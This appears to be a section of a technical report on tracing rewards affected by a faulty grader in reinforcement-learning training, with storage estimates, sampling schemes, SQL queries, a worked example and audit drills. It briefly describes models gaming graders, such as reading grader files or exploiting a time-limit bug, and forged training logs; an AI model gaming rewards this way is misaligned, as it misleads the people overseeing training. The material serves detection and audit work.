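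The average reward in a summary is unlikely to reveal the fault either. If half of all rollouts succeed, the average of 1,024 independent rewards typically varies by about 1.6 percentage points from one step to the next. Fifteen false successes would raise it by 1.5 points, within the normal variation. Rollouts of the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so the real variation is usually larger.

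Bigger batches make summaries less precise. NVIDIA's report on its Nemotron 3 Ultra model gives a global batch size of 8,192, with 16 rollouts per sample. If 8,192 is the number of rollouts, each step has 512 tasks, and a fault to which 0.01% of tasks are exposed reaches 5% of steps. If it is the number of tasks, the same fault reaches 56%. NVIDIA also trained on all its environments together and notes that, as the number of environments grows, each domain supplies only a small part of any batch. A fault in one domain would therefore tend to spread thinly over many steps, as the formula assumes.

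Summaries work much better when a fault is concentrated in time. Suppose a bad setting affects every task for ten steps before someone corrects it. The fault exposes 10,240 rewards, about as many as the 0.01% fault in the table, but an investigator has to mark only ten steps instead of more than 1,200, and every reward in those ten steps was exposed. If exposure is only partly concentrated, for example with most of it near the end of training, the formula overestimates the number of steps involved.

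### The size of a short record

A 200-byte record can hold five full 32-byte SHA-256 hashes, for the rollout, task, environment, grader and grader input. The remaining 40 bytes hold numbers such as the group, step, policy version, scores, advantage and status. Records for 100 million rollouts take up 20 GB before compression, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Longer fields, such as a judge's raw reply, belong with the transcript.

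Many of those bytes are repetitions. Apache Parquet's *Encodings*, the specification for a widely used column-based file format, describes how *dictionary encoding* removes them. The software divides each column into chunks, lists the distinct values in each chunk, and replaces every value with its position in that list. If three rows contain grader hash a61c and a fourth contains b7d0, the list holds the two hashes and the rows hold 0, 0, 0 and 1. *Run-length encoding* shortens this further by writing a long series of zeros as one zero and a count.

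In a chunk of one million rows with 40 grader versions, storing the full hash in every row would take 32 MB. Numbers from 0 to 39 need only six bits each, so the encoded column takes about 0.75 MB, plus 1.3 KB for the list of 40 hashes. Long runs of the same grader would make the column even smaller.

Dictionary encoding doesn't help with rollout hashes, because each one is different and the dictionary would be as long as the column. Parquet software stops using a dictionary that grows too large and writes the values in full. The grader-input hash is usually different for each rollout too. These two hashes stay at 64 bytes each, while the other three shrink to a few percent of their original size, so the table falls from 20 GB to about 11 GB. Parquet can also store the differences between consecutive numbers instead of the numbers themselves, so a column of rollout numbers that rise by one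 takes almost no space.

A team could record more detail by logging the advantage, probability ratio and clipping of every token. At 12 bytes per token, a rollout of 20,000 tokens would need 240 KB, or 1,200 times as much as its short record. Much of this data would be repeated in GRPO, where every token in a rollout has the same advantage. Coarser records have also reduced processing overhead in databases. *You Say 'What', I Hear 'Where' and 'Why'* (2018) describes a method for tracing the results of database queries, and tracing whole rows instead of individual cells cut its overhead by a factor of about ten. Row-level tracing is enough for many uses, according to the paper.

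### Why transcripts cost more

A transcript of 20,000 tokens takes about 80 KB at four bytes per token. 100 million rollouts of that size would take 8 TB, or 400 times as much as the short records. Rollouts can also be much longer. NVIDIA raised its limit from 48,000 to 64,000 tokens during the main training stage, and allowed 192,000 tokens and 200 turns when training a specialized software-engineering model. A 192,000-token transcript would take about 770 KB.

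Storage price alone is a weak reason to discard transcripts. At an assumed two cents per gigabyte per month, 20 GB of short records cost 40 cents a month and 8 TB of transcripts cost $160. Both amounts are small compared with the cost of generating 100 million rollouts.

The files an agent leaves behind can cost far more to store. Tests for a programming task run on the final state of the workspace, which the transcript may not fully describe. If each workspace took 50 MB, complete copies for every rollout would take up 5 petabytes and cost $100,000 a month at the same price. The team can avoid most of this cost by keeping one copy of the original container image and, for each rollout, saving only the files the agent changed.

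Storing only what is needed to reproduce a transcript on request could save storage. *Pipeline-Centric Provenance Model* (2010) tried this with the records of Montage, a scientific workflow. Keeping only what was needed to rerun the workflow was on average 70% more efficient in storage than keeping the full records. Reproducing the records takes computing time, so the paper assumes that people will rarely consult them and suggests keeping full records for popular data.

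A team can recalculate group averages and advantages from the stored rewards and settings, but it usually can't recover a discarded transcript. Rounding differences can change the regenerated text, and the exact weights may no longer exist if the team saved a checkpoint only every 20 steps.

### The case for summaries

The training system has to write every extra record, and a slow recorder can delay training. *High-throughput Ingest of Provenance Records into Accumulo* (2016) describes this problem for operating systems that track the activity of a whole computer. These systems produce complete records but also very large volumes of data, so the paper uses separate software to encode and store the records.

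Reward records are much less frequent. If the example run takes one step per minute, it produces about 17 rollouts per second and finishes in 68 days. Recording all five points in a rollout's life takes about 85 small writes per second, and the transcripts add 1.4 MB per second. An ordinary database can handle that. A run with a hundred times as many rollouts would need more careful engineering, such as collecting thousands of rows in memory and writing them together.

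Privacy is a better argument for summaries. Training tasks may include real conversations, customers' documents or code from private repositories, and a transcript repeats them along with the model's response. A team that stores transcripts has to control who can read them and find the right ones if somebody asks it to delete their data. The short record is safer but not anonymous, because anyone who can guess a short prompt can compute its hash and see whether it matches. The team can prevent this by mixing a secret key into hashes of sensitive text, but it will need the key to check those hashes in future investigations.

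Summaries are also simpler, because a program that writes one line per step can fail in fewer ways than one that links events from thousands of machines. A small research team may never look at anything but the summaries. Large records slow down searches, and a team without the staff to check for missing entries may learn more from accurate totals than from a rollout table with unknown gaps.

A team doesn't always need detailed records to find the rewards exposed to a fault. If a developer set the length penalty to the wrong value at the start and never changed it, the run configuration shows that every reward was exposed. The configuration is also enough for a small experiment with one grader and one kind of task. The team would still need component scores or transcripts to see which rewards changed, but if the run took only an afternoon, the team could repeat it instead.

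These arguments justify leaving out transcripts more often than short records. Short records contain no text, take little space and add few writes. They are worth keeping for every rollout, including those the trainer discards, in any run that may lead to a released model.

### Membership filters

A *Bloom filter* is a compact way to check whether a set contains an item. It begins as a row of bits set to 0. When the recorder adds a task hash, a formula selects several positions and the recorder sets them to 1. To look for a task later, an investigator checks the positions for its hash. If any of them is 0, the recorder never added the task. If all are 1, the task is probably in the set, but adding other tasks may have set the same bits.

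The coincidences produce false positives at a rate the team sets by choosing the filter's size. A rate of 1% takes about ten bits per item, so a filter for the 128 tasks in a step needs about 150 bytes, and filters for the whole run need 15 MB. If the recorder added every task, there are no false negatives, so an investigator won't overlook a step that used a faulty task.

If a faulty task appeared in 20 steps, searching 98,000 filters with a 1% false-positive rate would return those 20 steps and about 980 others that never used the task. In a search for 1,000 faulty tasks, almost every step in the run would match at least one by coincidence. Lowering the rate to one in 100,000 takes 24 bits per item, or 37 MB in total. A search for one faulty task would then return about one false step, and a search for 1,000 would wrongly return about 1% of the steps.

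An exact list of the 128 task hashes in every step would take only 400 MB and produce no false positives. The investigator could also read the list, whereas a filter can only be checked for hashes the investigator already has. Filters are a poor replacement for counts or short records, but they are useful as an index to transcript storage because they let a search skip most of the files that do not contain a given task.

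### Keeping transcripts for a random sample

Suppose the team keeps a short record of every rollout, but keeps transcripts only for a random 1% of groups. The transcripts then take 80 GB instead of 8 TB. If a fault exposes 1.5 million rewards, the sample contains about 15,000 of the exposed rollouts, in about 1,900 groups.

The team re-grades those 15,000 and finds that 600 rewards, or 4%, change. It can estimate from this that about 60,000 of the 1.5 million exposed rewards would change. If the rollouts behaved independently, the 95% margin of error would be about 5,000 rewards either way. Rollouts in the same group tend to resemble each other, so the margin could be as large as 13,000. The estimate is still accurate enough to judge whether the fault was minor. The short records provide the exact number of exposed rewards to which the team applies the 4%.

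However, the team can identify only the 600 changed rewards in the sample. The other 59,400 or so belong to exposed rollouts without transcripts, and no statistical method can pick them out. The team therefore can't list all the affected updates or correct their advantages for a replay. It can estimate how many changed rewards there were and how they were distributed over the run, but it would have to treat each remaining exposed reward as doubtful.

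The estimate is also poor for rare faults. If only 10,000 rewards are exposed, the sample contains about 100 of them. Finding four changed rewards among 100 independent rollouts is consistent with a true share of about 1% to 10%. If a fault changed one reward in each of 50 groups, the sample would have a 60% chance of missing all 50 changed rewards.

The team should sample whole groups, because it needs all eight rollouts to recalculate their advantages. It should also decide which groups to keep before grading them. Otherwise someone might keep only the interesting successes and bias the estimate. One simple method is to hash each group's identifier and keep the group if the result falls in the lowest 1% of possible values. Separate machines will then make the same choice without communicating.

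A grader that scored only 200 groups would have about two in the sample. The team can set a higher sampling rate for rarely used graders, provided it stores the rate with each group so that the investigator can weight each group correctly when estimating totals for the run.

### Full detail where faults are more likely

Keeping transcripts only for rollouts that look suspicious also saves space. *Retrofitting Applications with Provenance-Based Security Monitoring* (2016) tested a similar idea on a web store. Its software kept records in memory only for active requests, and the paper suggests saving potentially malicious ones to disk for later investigation. After six minutes, the records took up 3.9 MB instead of 15.7 MB.

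This works if the software can recognize an attack while it is happening. But a grading fault often produces ordinary-looking rewards, and the team may not know what to look for until weeks later. Choosing which transcripts to keep by the grader's age and origin is more practical. The team could keep every transcript from the first 200 steps of a new grader version, and every transcript scored by an outside supplier's grader, whose code and testing it may be unable to inspect. If these made up 10% of the rollouts, their transcripts would take 800 GB.

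Old graders can also begin to fail when the model learns to produce new kinds of answer, so the random sample should continue after the first 200 steps. The team could also keep all transcripts for several months after the run, then delete everything outside the sample and the high-risk groups. It would need to suspend deletion as soon as someone suspects a fault, because the transcripts closest to their deletion date may show when the fault began.

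If more than one row of the following table applies to a run, the team should keep the most detailed records that any of those rows requires, as far as its privacy rules allow.

| Situation | What to keep | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A short experiment with one fixed grader | Run configuration and batch summaries | A fault probably exposes the whole run, and the team can repeat it |
| A run that may lead to a released model | A short record for every rollout | The team can search again when it learns new details of a fault |
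| An established grader that runs only local code | Short records and transcripts for 1% of groups | The team can estimate how many rewards a fault changed |
| A new grader version | Short records and all transcripts for its first 200 steps, then the 1% sample | Nobody has yet seen the grader work on a full range of rollouts |
| A grader from an outside supplier | Short records and all transcripts | The team may be unable to inspect its code or learn of changes |
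| A hosted judge | Short records, all transcripts and the judge's raw replies | The provider may withdraw the judge |
| A run that the team may need to replay with corrected rewards | Short records, all transcripts and the sampling probabilities | A sample cannot identify every changed reward |
| Agents that work on large sets of files | Short records, transcripts and changed files | The tests need the final workspace, but complete copies are too large |
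| Tasks that contain personal data | Short records with keyed hashes, and transcripts with restricted access and a deletion date | The team can still count exposed rewards after it deletes the text |
| A recorder that cannot keep up with training | Counts per grader and task, with short records saved on each machine for later collection | The counts show how many short records should eventually arrive |

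## How to find every reward a faulty grader influenced

A trace starts from a description of a fault and should end with lists of the rewards exposed to the fault, the rewards it changed, the updates that used them and the models that came afterward. The invented example below goes through each stage.

In run-12, every optimizer step uses 128 tasks with eight rollouts each. For 5% of the tasks, the model must write a program that finishes within a time limit, and the script `run_timed.py` grades the result. From step 2,001 to step 2,240, a bug in the script makes it count tests that time out as passed. A month later, an engineer notices some very slow programs with a reward of 1.

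### Turning the bug report into a testable condition

Nobody can search a database for "the timed grader is broken". The investigator needs a condition that is either true or false for each reward. Here it has three parts:

- **Grader version:** the manifest includes `run_timed.py` with hash 7c15.
- **Task:** the task has a time limit.
- **Input:** any submitted program.

The last part is broad because the script reports only how many tests passed. If it had also logged running times, the investigator could have limited the condition to programs that reached the time limit.

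Three short programs are enough to test the condition. One is correct and fast, one is wrong and fast, and one waits until it times out. The faulty grader should accept the first and third, and the corrected grader should accept only the first. Verma recommends testing a reward on hand-built good, bad and near-miss answers before training, and a team that did this and kept the answers can reuse them here. The test also shows whether the stored copy of the old grader still runs.

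Some faults don't appear in the manifest. If a provider updated a hosted judge without notice, or one machine was overloaded, the condition has to use dates or machine names instead of a file hash.

### Finding the manifests and the exposed rewards

The first query finds every grader manifest that contains the faulty file:

```sql
SELECT manifest_hash
FROM manifest_parts
WHERE part_hash = '7c15';
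```

Suppose the search returns two manifests, b120 and b977, because someone raised the memory limit at step 2,100. The search would miss a copy of the script that has the same bug but a different comment, because the comment changes the hash. To find such copies, the investigator can run the waiting program through every stored version of `run_timed.py`. This also shows which version introduced the bug.

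The next query lists the rewards that those graders issued:

```sql
SELECT run, branch, rollout, group_id, reward
FROM rollouts
WHERE grader_hash IN ('b120', 'b977');
```

The query searches all runs because more than one may have used the same script. It returns the run and branch because rollout numbers may repeat between runs. Zhang had this kind of problem when matching records by task, step and identifier. One file had no field for the random seed that distinguished the training runs, so two of its 2,821 records could have come from more than one run. Matching individual rollouts, with the seed included, resolved both.

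The 240 steps contain 240 × 128 = 30,720 groups. The faulty grader scored 5% of them, or 1,536 groups, for a total of 1,536 × 8 = 12,288 exposed rewards. Every task that uses this grader has a time limit, so the task condition removes none of these rewards.

### Re-grading and recomputing the groups

The investigator now runs the corrected grader on all 12,288 stored rollouts and appends the new scores without replacing the old ones. At ten seconds per rollout, this takes about 34 processor-hours. Suppose 6% of the rewards (about 737) change, all from 1 to 0.

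If re-grading every rollout is impractical, it helps to re-grade a few from each task first, because grading errors are often concentrated in a few tasks. Zhang calculated that repairing the tests for 18 of 250 training tasks would remove about half of the rewards that the weak tests gave but the larger suite would have withheld.

A changed reward alters the advantages of its whole group, so the investigator next finds every group that contains one and recalculates all eight advantages:

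```sql
SELECT DISTINCT r.run, r.branch, r.group_id
FROM rollouts r
JOIN regrades g ON g.run = r.run
  AND g.branch = r.branch AND g.rollout = r.rollout
WHERE g.new_reward <> r.reward;
```

If each reward has an independent 6% chance of changing, the chance that none of a group's eight rewards changes is 0.94^8, or 61%. About 600 of the 1,536 groups (39%) therefore contain at least one changed reward. Correcting those rewards alters about 600 × 8 = 4,800 advantages, more than six times the number of changed rewards.

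*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) recomputed advantages in this way without training a model. It sampled 24,998 groups of eight answers to math problems, scored them with four rule-based checkers and compared the resulting advantages. Between the two checkers that differed most, at least one advantage changed sign in 0.83% of groups. Under any one checker, about two-thirds of the groups had zero advantage for every answer. Exposed groups like these influence training only if the correction makes their rewards differ, or if the original rewards differed because of the fault.

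### Listing the updates and choosing a checkpoint

Suppose the previous query saved its results in a table called `altered_groups`. The link table, here called `uses`, has a row for every use of a rollout in an optimizer step. The next query combines the two:

```sql
SELECT DISTINCT u.run, u.branch, u.step
FROM altered_groups a
JOIN rollouts r ON r.run = a.run
  AND r.branch = a.branch AND r.group_id = a.group_id
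JOIN uses u ON u.run = r.run
  AND u.branch = r.branch AND u.rollout = r.rollout;
```

The query follows every rollout in an altered group, including those whose own rewards were correct. If the trainer normalizes across the batch or uses a critic, the query has to extend beyond the group.

In run-12, each batch produces one optimizer step, so the 1,536 exposed groups average 6.4 per step over 240 steps. Each exposed group has a 61% chance of containing no changed reward. If the groups are spread evenly, a step has about a 4.2% chance (0.61^6.4) of containing no changed reward, so about 230 of the 240 steps are affected. If the trainer picks tasks at random, some steps have more exposed groups than others, and the expected number of affected steps falls to about 221.

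| Result | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed groups | 240 × 128 × 0.05 | 1,536 |
| Exposed rewards | 1,536 × 8 | 12,288 |
| Changed rewards | 12,288 × 0.06 | about 737 |
| Altered groups | 1,536 × (1 − 0.94^8) | about 600 |
| Altered advantages | 600 × 8 | about 4,800 |
| Affected updates | 240 × (1 − 0.61^6.4) | about 230 |

The fault affected nearly every step but only about 2% of the groups in those steps (600 of 30,720). Reporting only the share of steps would make the fault sound much worse than reporting only the share of groups.

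The assumption of independence matters because eight attempts at the same task often use the same slow method, so a time-limit bug would tend to affect several of them or none. Xin measured a correlation of 0.53 between checking errors in the same group and calculated that a group of eight then provides about as much information as 1.7 independent answers. The correlation may partly reflect how hard each problem was, and it varied with the type of answer, from about zero for answers with units to 0.69 for square roots.

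Suppose the changes in run-12 had a correlation of 0.53 and followed the beta-binomial distribution, a common model for clustered yes-or-no events. About 737 rewards would still change, but in only about 224 groups. In about 16 of those groups, all eight rewards would drop from 1 to 0, so every advantage would be zero before and after the correction. The fault would then have altered about 208 groups, 1,660 advantages and 145 updates. The formulas help plan an investigation, but the final report should use the counts that the queries return.

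The last checkpoint before the first affected update is the latest one free of the fault. If that update is step 2,001, the query is:

```sql
SELECT MAX(step)
FROM checkpoints
WHERE run = 'run-12' AND branch = 'a' AND step < 2001;
```

With a checkpoint every 20 steps, this returns the checkpoint at step 2,000. If the branch began after a rollback, the investigator may have to continue the search in the branch it came from. When a decision can't wait for re-grading, the investigator can safely use the first step that used any exposed reward in place of the first affected update. In Anthropic's rollback of Claude Mythos Preview, the checkpoint also had to predate a learned behavior, and a search for grader hashes would not have located that behavior.

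### Following the fault into other models

Every checkpoint from step 2,001 onward contains the effects of the fault, and so does any model that continued training from one of them. Suppose the metadata graph stores these relationships in a table called `model_links`, with one row for each parent and child. A recursive query, which repeats until it finds no new models, can follow the whole chain:

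```sql
WITH RECURSIVE later_models(model) AS (
  SELECT model FROM checkpoints
  WHERE run = 'run-12' AND branch = 'a' AND step >= 2001
  UNION
  SELECT l.child
  FROM model_links l
  JOIN later_models m ON l.parent = m.model
)
SELECT model FROM later_models;
```

The table needs a column for the type of relationship, because a child model can inherit a fault without inheriting any weights. According to Redwood Research, OpenAI sometimes trains models on the outputs of earlier ones. An affected model may also serve as a judge in another run, whose graders could look sound even though one of them came from run-12.

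Reused rollouts need a separate search because developers often build training sets from a model's successful attempts, and the bug labeled 737 failures as successes. If half of the 12,288 exposed rewards were 1, about 12% of the recorded successes (737 of 6,144) were false. A model trained to imitate them would learn directly from the slow programs, even if its starting weights were unaffected by the bug.

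```sql
SELECT d.dataset, COUNT(*)
FROM dataset_items d
JOIN regrades g ON g.run = d.source_run
  AND g.branch = d.source_branch AND g.rollout = d.source_rollout
WHERE g.old_reward = 1 AND g.new_reward = 0
GROUP BY d.dataset;
```

This works only if whoever builds a dataset keeps the original identifiers. A hash of the text can't replace them, because it changes when someone shortens or reformats a transcript. When the query finds a dataset, the investigator adds every model trained on it to the recursive query's starting list and reruns that recursive query.

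### What can go wrong in re-grading

Re-grading requires the original rollout. If a team follows Verma's suggestion and logs only a sample of training rollouts when the full volume is too large, it can re-grade only that sample.

A transcript may not be enough to regrade a rollout, because the agent may have written its program to a temporary folder, installed a library or changed a database before the grader ran. Repeating the agent's tool calls doesn't always restore that state, since a package may have a new version or a website may have changed. The investigator can test the reconstruction by running the old grader first. If the old grader no longer gives the rollout its original score, a different score from the corrected grader is weak evidence about the fault.

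That control run also measures how much the old grader's scores ordinarily vary between runs. Suppose its new scores differ from its archived ones on 1% of the exposed rollouts, or about 123. Some of the 737 changes may then also be noise. Subtracting the 123, as Yorke did with a judge's prompts, gives a rough total of 614 changes due to the correction. Running both graders several times helps identify which changes those are.

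Re-grading on faster machines can hide a reward that the fault changed. A program that originally ran out of time but received a reward of 1 may now finish and pass, so the corrected grader also returns 1. The control run would miss the change too, because the old grader still returns 1. The investigator should therefore match the original processor limits, or at least examine programs that finish close to the time limit.

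The hardest problem is finding a trustworthy corrected grader. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* compares the judge used in training with a stronger "golden" judge, and warns that agreement between them doesn't establish that an answer is correct. A larger test suite may also leave out the tests in a smaller one. For 313 of the 378 tasks that Zhang considered, the original tests and the larger suite had no test in common. Replacing one suite with the other would drop some valid checks, so it is safer to run both.

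Human review helps, but it needs careful rules. Zhang first had someone check 24 supposedly wrong programs by hand, but abandoned the check because eight of the verdicts depended on quirks of the tests. A second check also failed, after evidence overturned six of 20 verdicts. Zhang then wrote rules for auditing all the disputed rewards. As the rules accounted for more defects in the larger suite, the share judged to be wrong code fell from 68.84% to 59.91% and finally to 47.57%. The stored programs were the same each time, so a report of changed rewards should include the rules used to count them.

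*Verifier Errors in RLVR* shows that the grader's feedback alone can reveal only so much about its errors. Its proposed correction uses correctness labels from an audit of some responses. In run-12, reviewers could read 100 of the 737 changed rollouts and 100 of the 11,551 unchanged ones. If they read only changed rollouts, they would miss every failure that both the faulty and corrected graders accept. If they found one such failure in the unchanged sample, the best estimate would be about 116 among all the unchanged rollouts, with a 95% interval from about 3 to 630. A larger sample would be worthwhile if a decision depended on this number.

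### Reporting a range when records are incomplete

Suppose transcripts are missing for 10% of the exposed rollouts, or 1,229. The investigator re-grades the other 11,059 and finds about 664 changed rewards. The total is therefore between about 664, if re-grading would have changed none of the remaining 1,229 rewards, and about 1,893, if it would have changed all of them.

The short records can narrow this range. The bug can only turn a failure into a success, so a missing rollout with an original reward of 0 cannot have changed. If half of the missing rollouts had a reward of 0, at most 614 or 615 of the missing rollouts could have changed, and the upper limit falls to about 1,278. The table uses the same reasoning for the groups and updates, again assuming independent changes and an even spread of tasks.

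| Result | At least | Best estimate | At most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed rewards | 12,288 | 12,288 | 12,288 |
| Changed rewards | 664 | 737 | 1,278 |
| Altered groups | 551 | 600 | 898 |
| Affected updates | 226 | 230 | 239 |

The missing transcripts nearly double the possible number of changed rewards but barely affect the number of affected updates, because almost every step already contains a confirmed change. A team could therefore choose a checkpoint without the missing transcripts, but it couldn't replay the updates with corrected advantages, because it doesn't know which of the rewards without transcripts to correct.

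The best estimate assumes that the missing rollouts resemble the others, which may be false. For example, if the storage system rejected very long transcripts, and long transcripts tended to contain slow programs, the missing rewards would be more likely than the others to have changed. The upper and lower limits don't depend on this assumption, so the report should give them even when the team is fairly confident in its estimate.

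Missing entries are worse than missing transcripts, because the investigator can't tell which grader scored the rollout. The 240 steps used 245,760 rollouts. If the recorder lost 1% of the entries, or 2,458, a search of the remaining entries would find about 12,165 exposed rewards. The true number could be anywhere from there up to 14,623 if the investigator knew nothing else about the missing rollouts, but usually the investigator does know something. For example, if the entries for seven of a group's eight rollouts survive and the same grader scored all seven, the eighth almost certainly had the same task and grader.

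The list of updates can show the same uncertainty by marking each step as confirmed, possible or cleared. A step is confirmed if re-grading found a change that altered an advantage, and possible if it used an exposed group with a missing transcript whose reward could have changed. A step is cleared only if the records are complete and no advantage changed. Steps with missing entries should also be marked possible, because clearing them would make a run look unaffected when the recorder had failed completely.

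### Rollouts that the sound grader never saw

Suppose re-grading changes 3% of the exposed rewards in the first 20 steps and 9% in the last 20. The model may have learned that slow programs earn a reward and started writing more of them. Re-grading correctly marks the later programs as failures, but it cannot supply the programs a model trained with the right scores would have written instead. Some of those might have used a faster method the affected model never tried.

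The 737 changed rewards are therefore the errors in the run that took place. They don't show how a run with a sound grader would have differed, because getting that run's rollouts requires retraining from checkpoint 2,000 with the corrected grader.

A rise from 3% to 9% doesn't prove that the model learned anything from the fault, because the later tasks might have had tighter time limits. Comparing the same tasks at different steps would help rule that out, and so would sampling new attempts from checkpoint 2,000, as Zhang did with untrained models.

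### Planting a fault to test the records

A team can test its trace by planting a fault whose effects it already knows. The simplest such fault is a new comment in a grader's code, which changes the hash without changing any score, so the team can use it even in an important run. The investigator then has to find every reward from that version of the grader.

To test the later stages, the team has to change some rewards, for example by subtracting 0.01 whenever the hash of a rollout's identifier falls in the lowest 5% of possible values. The identifier is unrelated to what the model wrote, so the change doesn't favor any behavior, but it can still have a large effect on single updates. If seven rollouts in a group score 1 and the eighth is lowered to 0.99, dividing by the standard deviation gives the eighth an advantage of about −2.65, almost the same as if it had scored 0. The team should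 therefore do this test in a small training run and delete the weights afterward.

Suppose the small run has 32 tasks per step with eight rollouts each, and the altered grader scores 10% of the tasks on average for 20 steps. That exposes 64 groups, or 512 rewards. The person who plants the fault keeps a list of these rewards outside the normal records and gives the investigator only a plausible bug report. Three hours later, the investigator returns 520 rewards, of which 500 are on the list.

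| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed rewards found | 500 of 512 | 97.7% |
| Exposed rewards missed | 512 − 500 | 12 |
| Rewards wrongly included | 20 of 520 | 3.8% |
| Time from bug report to list | | 3 hours |

The 12 missed rewards need the most attention. If they all came from one machine, that machine may have kept the old grader in memory and reported the wrong hash. In a large run, the same mistake could make the search miss thousands of rewards. The 20 wrongly included rewards only add some re-grading time.

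Later drills can be harder. The team might put the fault in a judge's prompt or a hidden test instead of the main script, or restore the original file after only an hour. It might also stop a machine halfway through, restart from a checkpoint, or copy some of the rollouts into another model's training data. Repeating the search six months later would show whether the old manifests still exist and whether the team can still read them.

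The drill should start from a symptom instead of a hash, because finding the right hash may take longer than any other part of the work. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a study of how practitioners handle faults, found that they trace backward from a warning to see what changed upstream. Teams often already had the information they needed in versioned code and stored configurations, but it wasn't connected to their monitoring.

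No AI developer appears to have published a drill that plants a grader fault in a reinforcement learning run and measures how many of the affected rewards a trace finds. The closest example is in *Verify, Don't Trust* (2026), which describes AI agents that develop models for recommending videos. The paper paired ten valid states of the system with ten known faults, including a changed evaluator, and its automatic checks admitted every valid state and blocked every fault. Several of those checks existed only because a similar failure had already happened, so the result doesn't show how they would handle a new kind of fault. The test also didn't measure whether an investigator can later find everything a fault affected.

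### Checks to run every day

A recorder can break between drills. Three routine checks catch many of the gaps that would make a trace incomplete.

**The counts balance.** Every sampled rollout should have been used or discarded, or should still be waiting. Suppose 1,000 rollouts are waiting at midnight and the inference engine samples 1,500,000 more during the day, for a total of 1,501,000. The trainer uses 1,474,560 of them for the first time, the software discards 25,000, including failures, and 1,400 are waiting at the next midnight. These add up to 1,500,960, so 40 rollouts are missing. The engine's count has to come from its own log, not from the rollout table.

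**Every hash resolves.** Each grader and task hash in the rollout table should lead to a stored manifest. This query finds grader hashes that don't:

```sql
SELECT r.grader_hash, COUNT(*)
FROM rollouts r
LEFT JOIN manifests m ON m.manifest_hash = r.grader_hash
WHERE m.manifest_hash IS NULL
GROUP BY r.grader_hash;
```

The check should also open a random sample of the stored files and transcripts and recompute their hashes, because the database can still list a file that no longer exists.

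**The advantages match.** A program recalculates the advantages for a sample of complete groups from the stored rewards and settings, then compares them with the advantages the trainer used. A mismatch may mean that someone overwrote a reward, a late score replaced the one the trainer read, a rollout has the wrong group identifier, or an update to the training software changed the formula. The comparison has to allow for rounding because many trainers use bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which values between 1 and 2 are about 0.008 apart. A correct advantage can therefore differ from the recalculated one by about 0.004. Precision can affect decisions too. Verma found that calculating one training measure with 32-bit instead of 64-bit numbers changed whether a model passed a check.

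*Avalon-M1* reports a similar routine audit. Every one to three days, its developers examined between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions from 147 training environments. They looked for sessions with more than one final result, results that the system accepted after a session ended, and rewards that were not finite numbers. They also looked for attempts to read the grader's files, and for large numbers of sessions with exactly the same score, which usually meant that a constant answer was earning that score. For the three best sessions in each environment, they rebuilt the graded work from its edit history and checked what it did. They confirmed every finding in the raw event logs before acting on it.

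These checks test only whether the records agree with one another, which false records can also do. *Auditability Is Not One Property* similarly states that its own replay and provenance checks do not certify the original training process. Repeating part of the training is a stronger test. *SciCheck* (2026) describes an earlier method, Proof-of-Learning, in which the trainer logs checkpoints and the data used between them, and a verifier repeats some of the steps to see whether it reaches the same weights. But later researchers showed that an attacker could construct a log that passes this test with less work than honest training takes. A team worried about poisoning still needs the separate recorder and the independent counts, because someone who controls the whole log can make all three daily checks pass.
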